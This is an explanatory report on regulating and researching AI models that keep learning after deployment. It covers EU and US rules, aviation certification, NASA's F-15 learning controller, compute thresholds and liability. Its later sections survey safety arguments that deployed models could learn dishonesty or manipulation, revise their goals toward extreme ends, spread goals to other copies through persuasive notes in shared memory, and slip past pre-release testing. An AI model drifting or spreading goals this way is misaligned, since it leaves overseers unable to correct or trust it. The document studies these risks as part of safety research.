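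The Act requires evidence of compliance and does not explicitly require new labels for each update. But providers must declare their systems' accuracy, and the supplier in the example could not know that errors remained below 8% without finding out which borrowers repaid. Many of these systems therefore need labels in practice.

In the US, the FDA reviews every change control plan before authorising it. The EU's AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A provider using the EU's exception could therefore set the limits on its own system's learning without an outside body approving them first, although authorities can investigate later.

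Nobody yet knows how well these provisions work, because the duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

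### Why aviation starts with frozen models

The AI Act leaves most aircraft systems to aviation regulators, who have been more cautious about models that learn in operation. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which covers models that learn before approval and are then frozen, but excludes those that learn in operation. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal rules based on this work.

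The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation. It treats them differently because testing a fixed version before use cannot establish how a learning system will behave later. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard for certifying machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The drafts cover models trained offline on labelled data.

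These limits reflect the process of certifying aircraft software, in which engineers trace each function to a requirement, test it, and control every later change to the approved version. They cannot do this for a network whose weights change during a flight. The exclusion of such systems from the first standards does not show that the systems cannot fly, only that certifiers lack an agreed way to verify them.

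### NASA's F-15 that learned in flight

NASA had flown a learning system years earlier. In the 2000s, its Intelligent Flight Control System project used a modified F-15 fighter to test neural networks meant to help pilots keep control after damage or a mechanical failure. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* (2007), Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe flights in which the software imitated a jammed stabilator, one of the movable tail surfaces.

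A conventional controller calculated the basic commands, and a reference model specified how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. The network only added corrections, and its weights changed during the flight to reduce the difference between the specified response and the measured one. For example, if the pilot pulled the nose up and the jammed surface also made the aircraft roll at five degrees a second, the desired roll rate would be zero, so the error would be five degrees a second. The network would learn to command an opposing roll.

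The F-15's network received a correct target and a measurement of its error many times a second. Nobody had to label the data by hand, but this was very different from learning from inputs alone. Engineers had also fixed the desired response in advance, so the network had little room to change what counted as success.

To protect the aircraft, the software limited how far and how fast the network's corrections could move the controls, and the pilot could switch the network off and return to conventional control. These are the same kinds of protection as a drift bound and a fallback controller. The failure was simulated, so switching off the experiment also restored use of the stabilator.

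With the network learning, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. But it also tended to oscillate in roll, and the pilots' attempts to correct the movement made it worse. This problem arose from the pilot and the changing controller acting together, so testing the network alone would probably not have revealed it.

Other researchers on the project looked for ways to verify the network while it was learning. *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers for High Assurance Systems* (Gupta and Schumann, 2004) describes software that estimates the uncertainty of the network's output and displays it as an error bar. A wide bar indicates that the network has not yet settled on a reliable correction. But a narrow bar can't prove that the aircraft is safe, because the estimated uncertainty can be low even when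 the correction interacts badly with the pilot.

The flights show that an aircraft can carry a learning controller within strict limits, with constant measurements and a trained test pilot. Certifiers would also need evidence that such a controller would be safe on thousands of airliners in every kind of weather and failure, which a short series of test flights could not provide.

### Compute thresholds and models that change after release

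General-purpose models lack the narrow task and measurable limits of a flight controller, so regulators often use training computation as a rough measure of what a model might be able to do. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later training by the developer toward the total.

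Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that such measures would become less reliable if users' activity changed what models can do. A rough calculation shows when this would matter. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model with seven billion parameters that learns from a million tokens a day uses

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 4.2 × 10¹⁶

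calculations a day. After ten years, one user's copy would have used about 1.5 × 10²⁰, which is 0.0015% of the EU threshold. The copy might have learned something dangerous long before then, but the threshold would not detect it.

If a million such users all trained one shared model, however, the updates would use 4.2 × 10²² calculations a day and reach the EU threshold in about eight months, assuming they count as training. A compute threshold could therefore still cover some large shared systems, but not separate copies that each learn from a single user.

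A 2026 opinion column in Mint, by a partner at the law firm Trilegal, makes a similar argument about small models. It cites the *SEAL* puzzle test, which is weak evidence that small models will outgrow regulation by learning in use, because the researchers hand-picked the puzzles. The argument about separate copies doesn't depend on that test.

Testing before release has the same limitation as a compute threshold. In Wilf-Townsend's example, auditors test a model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A university laboratory or drug company might later increase that ability unintentionally through ordinary research.

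Some legal scholars want to regulate AI companies' practices instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend warns that this approach could also be less effective if models change in important ways after the company has finished its work. He suggests that regulators might examine individual users' copies or restrict how developers allow their models to change. Monitoring every copy could expose private conversations and business records. Restricting changes would be closer to the FDA's approach, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use for a regulator to judge each change against.

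These problems have mostly not arisen yet, because when Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025, no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use. Legislators wrote existing laws mainly for models that companies train, test and release, so those laws are little evidence of whether regulators could supervise a self-updating one.

### Who is liable for what a model learns

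Wilf-Townsend illustrates the liability question with three parties. A developer trains a model to avoid racial discrimination. A software company adapts it for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate while using it. The agent caused the change but may have had no way to recognise it. The developer has the expertise to prevent such changes but no longer controls the model, while the software company chose to sell it for a sensitive use.

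At present, AI companies usually both understand and control their models, which makes the companies an obvious target for regulation. If models learned from their users, some of that control would pass to the users, who know much less about the models. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong case for holding users responsible when they deliberately train a model to break the law, but he leaves open how much responsibility the developer should share.

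The column in Mint proposes a much sharper division of liability, based on electricity supply. The power company's liability ends at the meter, and the household is responsible for its own wiring and appliances. The column argues that, similarly, developers should have to build safeguards that survive continued learning, but should not be liable for what users then teach the model. Those who deploy it should be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken every precaution.

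This would give a hospital or law firm a strong reason to be careful. But the comparison with electricity is imperfect, because a household's wiring is separate from the power station. What a model learns depends on both the user's data and the developer's method of updating it. The same data could cause one model to lose its safeguards but not another. Strict liability for deployers alone would also put the cost on people who may be unable to inspect or repair the model.

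The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes, so selling a model that learns does not by itself transfer responsibility for its later behaviour to the buyer.

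The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, and damage to private property. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so the insurance example would fall under other laws. In either case, a court would need to know how the model behaved when it was sold, which updates followed, and what data produced them. If the companies had kept only the latest version, the court might be unable to tell whether the model had the fault from the start or learned it from the agent.

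## What researchers argue about models that keep learning

General-purpose models that learn from everyday use barely exist, so researchers have few results on how they would behave, and much of the debate rests on expert argument. Experts can use argument to identify benefits and dangers worth testing, but not to measure how large they are. Several of these experts run or work for companies that hope to build such models.

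### The case for learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, draws on his work as a podcast host. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. His main complaint was that they didn't improve with practice. A model could pick up his taste from corrections during a session, but lost it when the session ended. Patel still hires human editors, who improve by noticing many small things.

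Patel compares instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone through notes. Each student gets one attempt, and the teacher then writes notes on what went wrong and gives them to the next student, who has never played. Patel doubts that any notes would be good enough. Summaries also leave things out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid an improvement he had worked out with it because its summary of the session omitted the reason for the change.

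In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a later post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel adds that most jobs involve many small skills specific to one workplace. A biologist told him that she had to judge whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel objects that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a separate training process for one laboratory's slides, then another for the next small task. This is a serious practical argument against relying only on supervised learning, even where labels are available.

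Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview in November 2025. He pointed out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagines a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error. Tests before release could measure how well it learns, but they couldn't predict what it will believe after a year in a hospital.

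Some commentators doubt that AI must keep learning in order to have a large effect. Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models could transform society even if they don't keep learning.

### A system that manages its own training

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that AI developers have "outsourced" learning to human experts. When conditions change, people have to collect data, choose a training method and build a new version. More training data can't solve this, because the world keeps producing new cases. They propose a system with three parts:

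| Part | What it does | Example from people | Weakness or open problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | Learns by observation | Babies become specialised in recognising human faces | Cannot choose useful data and struggles to tell causes from correlations |
| System B | Learns by acting | Toddlers learn to walk by trial and error | Needs many attempts and a well-defined reward |
| System M | Decides when to observe, act or replay memories | The brain blocks most movement and sensation during sleep while it replays experiences | Needs reliable signals about how learning is going |

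System A would predict the results of actions so that System B didn't have to try everything, and System B would seek out informative data for System A to learn from. With the ship motors, a system like this might notice a rise in temperature, briefly reduce the power, and observe how the motor cools. This might help it tell whether the cooling is weaker or the motor has a fault, which temperature readings alone may not show.

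But System M would rely partly on the system's own uncertainty and prediction errors. If the true outcomes never arrived, it could miss confident mistakes, as label-free monitors do.

Dupoux and colleagues propose to develop System M through simulated evolution. A set of parameters φ, similar to genes, fixes the rules of System M and the starting state of the other two parts. Each simulated agent then learns throughout its life while System M stays the same:

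(next A, next B) = Update(M, A, B, environment)

An outer process searches for the φ that gives the best score over a whole life. This takes a lot of compute because each life provides only one score. A million lives with a million learning steps each would take a trillion steps.

People would still design the environments and the fitness function, which scores the system. Instead of labelling examples, they would define what counts as a successful life, and a mistake in that definition could affect everything the system learned. Dupoux and colleagues compare this risk to addiction in animals. Evolution favours reproduction, but animals follow internal signals such as pleasure, which can lead them to harm themselves.

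They describe the design as a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning across many fields is probably decades away. They also accept that more freedom to explore makes it harder to keep a system to its intended goals, and suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to constrain it. They argue that autonomous learning would be useful, but leave largely open how to make it trustworthy.

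### Learning from consequences

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect AI to move in a similar direction. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" with Sutton's earlier argument that systems which learn with massive computing power eventually outperform those built around human intuition. According to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), the essay describes a shift from learning only from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations.

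Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from an action's effects in the world rather than from a person's judgement of the action beforehand. This could let a system discover a good idea that experts would have rejected. But these effects are natural labels, and they have the same weaknesses as other natural labels. For example, a farming system rewarded for crop yields might recommend more and more fertiliser, even as the fertiliser pollutes a river that nobody monitors.

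Sutton has since co-founded the company Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep updating its approximations of it. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their training method, continual backprop. Curing it would remove a major practical obstacle, but models could still learn false things.

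### Why useful learning may not be trustworthy

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that AI and human learning differ in degree. He guesses that people learn at work mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning could work much the same way, but current models learn less from each attempt. They are also worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for judging it favourably.

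Developers could make continual learning much more powerful without making it more reliable. A model that learned more from each attempt would be more useful, but if it still misjudged its work, it would also learn its mistakes faster.

Human workers misjudge themselves too, but one person's bad habits mostly don't spread to others. Patel expects copies of an AI to pool what they learn in different jobs, so that one model in effect learns them all. When he raised this in their interview, Sutskever replied that broad deployment would probably bring rapid economic growth. Pooling is one of the main attractions of continual learning, but it could also spread one copy's mistake to thousands of workplaces.

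### How a model's goals might change in use

A 2026 series of posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, makes a detailed case for caution. One post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that the risks are much greater if a model can move arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested, if people can't read what it has learned, or if many copies share the same memory.

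Their simplest concern is that developers lose control over the training data. Before release, a company can remove tasks that encourage bad behaviour. After release, the model's job determines what it learns. They compare this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, or salespeople who become more manipulative. They also cite an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use. In tests, small models refused less often after training on harmless requests, which makes this concern more credible.

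The authors also expect agents to revise their goals by reflecting on them. They call it "value systematization" when an agent comes to see its existing values as examples of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person with ordinary moral beliefs might become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare. The same process might lead an agent to care more about animals or, in an extreme version, to favour killing everyone to end suffering.

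An agent could start to reflect on its goals when being helpful conflicts with being harmless, or when human preferences are unclear. Developers may also encourage reflection, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. A learning agent could keep its conclusions after a chat ends and act on them later. The authors acknowledge that several researchers disagree with them about how much agents will reflect on their goals. Their argument about reflection rests on reasoning and comparisons with people, so it is weaker than their argument about training data.

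Goals might also spread between copies of a model through shared memory. This idea draws on Alex Mallen's argument that some values spread especially well. Suppose one agent likes short answers but doesn't care what other agents do, while another wants future copies to share its aims. The second has a reason to write persuasive instructions in a shared file, so its aims may spread even if they don't make the agents better at their work.

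Chatbot characters called "spiral personas" are a limited precedent for AI characters that spread between users. They persuaded users to post prompts that helped other people call up the same character. With shared memory, a character could spread without people passing on prompts. Keeping that memory in text that people can read is not a complete defence, because text files are easy to copy.

### When safety training no longer comes last

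Developers currently finish safety training, test the model and freeze it, so no later training can undo their work. Some researchers call this the last-mover advantage. If a model keeps learning from its users, the users influence it after the developers do. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* similarly notes that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, unchanging base model.

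Testing before release would also become less informative. After months of work, an agent might remember a long chain of connected events that evaluators would struggle to simulate realistically. One response is trajectory evaluation, which tests copies of the agent as they learn, but repeated testing is expensive.

Another safeguard is to remove dangerous material from a model's original training data, but a learning agent could find that material later, or a malicious user could supply it in small pieces. Current services for customising models, by contrast, can check a customer's whole dataset at once, which makes a harmful pattern easier to spot. If the agent stored what it learned as text, a filter could at least check what it had kept.

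The researchers suggest that developers could regain part of their advantage by giving the model a small amount of character training, which aims to instil stable values, each day before the updated version goes into use. Alternatively, companies could keep the learning model to themselves and regularly release tested snapshots. The public would then use a series of frozen models, and most of the risk would remain inside the company. The researchers warn that competition from open models could push companies towards riskier designs.

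### Safety benefits and a small survey

Continual learning could also make AI safer in some ways. If an agent's memories were readable, people could monitor them as well as its actions and reasoning, although researchers would have to check that the memories reflect what drives its behaviour. An agent that remembered its past actions could also explain them better, if it were honest.

Continual learning might also let developers correct bad behaviour faster. They now often respond to a problem by adding an instruction to the system prompt, but they could instead retrain the agent on the situation it handled badly. The researchers concede, however, that methods that teach skills well may not correct values as well.

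Sutskever thinks alignment may be difficult because models generalise unreliably, including when they learn human values. If so, better generalisation could make continual learning both more useful and safer. He regards the effects of much better generalisation as an open question.

The LessWrong authors also sent a survey, based on an earlier draft of their posts, to several people they considered knowledgeable. These people can point out errors and suggest experiments, but their answers can't show what most researchers believe, and a majority of researchers could be wrong anyway. Even if ten respondents had been chosen at random and seven agreed with a claim, the share of all researchers who agreed could plausibly be from 35% to 93%.

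### Forecasts and what has happened so far

Experts disagree widely about when continual learning will arrive, partly because they mean different things by it:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted by Transformer | "Solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Companies will probably release something they call continual learning in 2026, but the human level may take another 5 to 10 years |
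| A writer of the scenario *AI 2027*, replying to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay | An even chance by the end of 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | An even chance by 2032 that AI learns any office job as easily as a person |
| Dupoux and colleagues, March 2026 | Fully autonomous learning across many fields is probably decades away |

According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed.

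Patel and the *AI 2027* writer disagree mainly about whether AI will speed up AI research. The writer expects automated researchers to bring forward advances that would otherwise come around 2032. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build that ability. He also notes that AI companies spend heavily on teaching models particular skills, such as using Excel, which suggests to him that they don't expect models to learn such skills on the job soon.

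By early October 2026, public evidence did not show that Douglas's prediction had come true, though the year was not over. In March, Dupoux and colleagues still described models as learning essentially nothing once deployed. Products did have lasting text memory, and Cursor reported that it could release a retrained version of Composer as often as every five hours. In *AI 2027*, training on new data, including data from real work, begins in early 2027, first weekly and later daily. Cursor had already exceeded that pace, but only for programming and with tests before each release.

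The phrase "solved in a satisfying way" is too vague to score precisely. The LessWrong series offers a clearer standard, under which an effective continual learner updates constantly during use, learns efficiently and keeps its existing abilities. A model could meet all three conditions while learning to deceive its users, so meeting them would not show that people could trust it.
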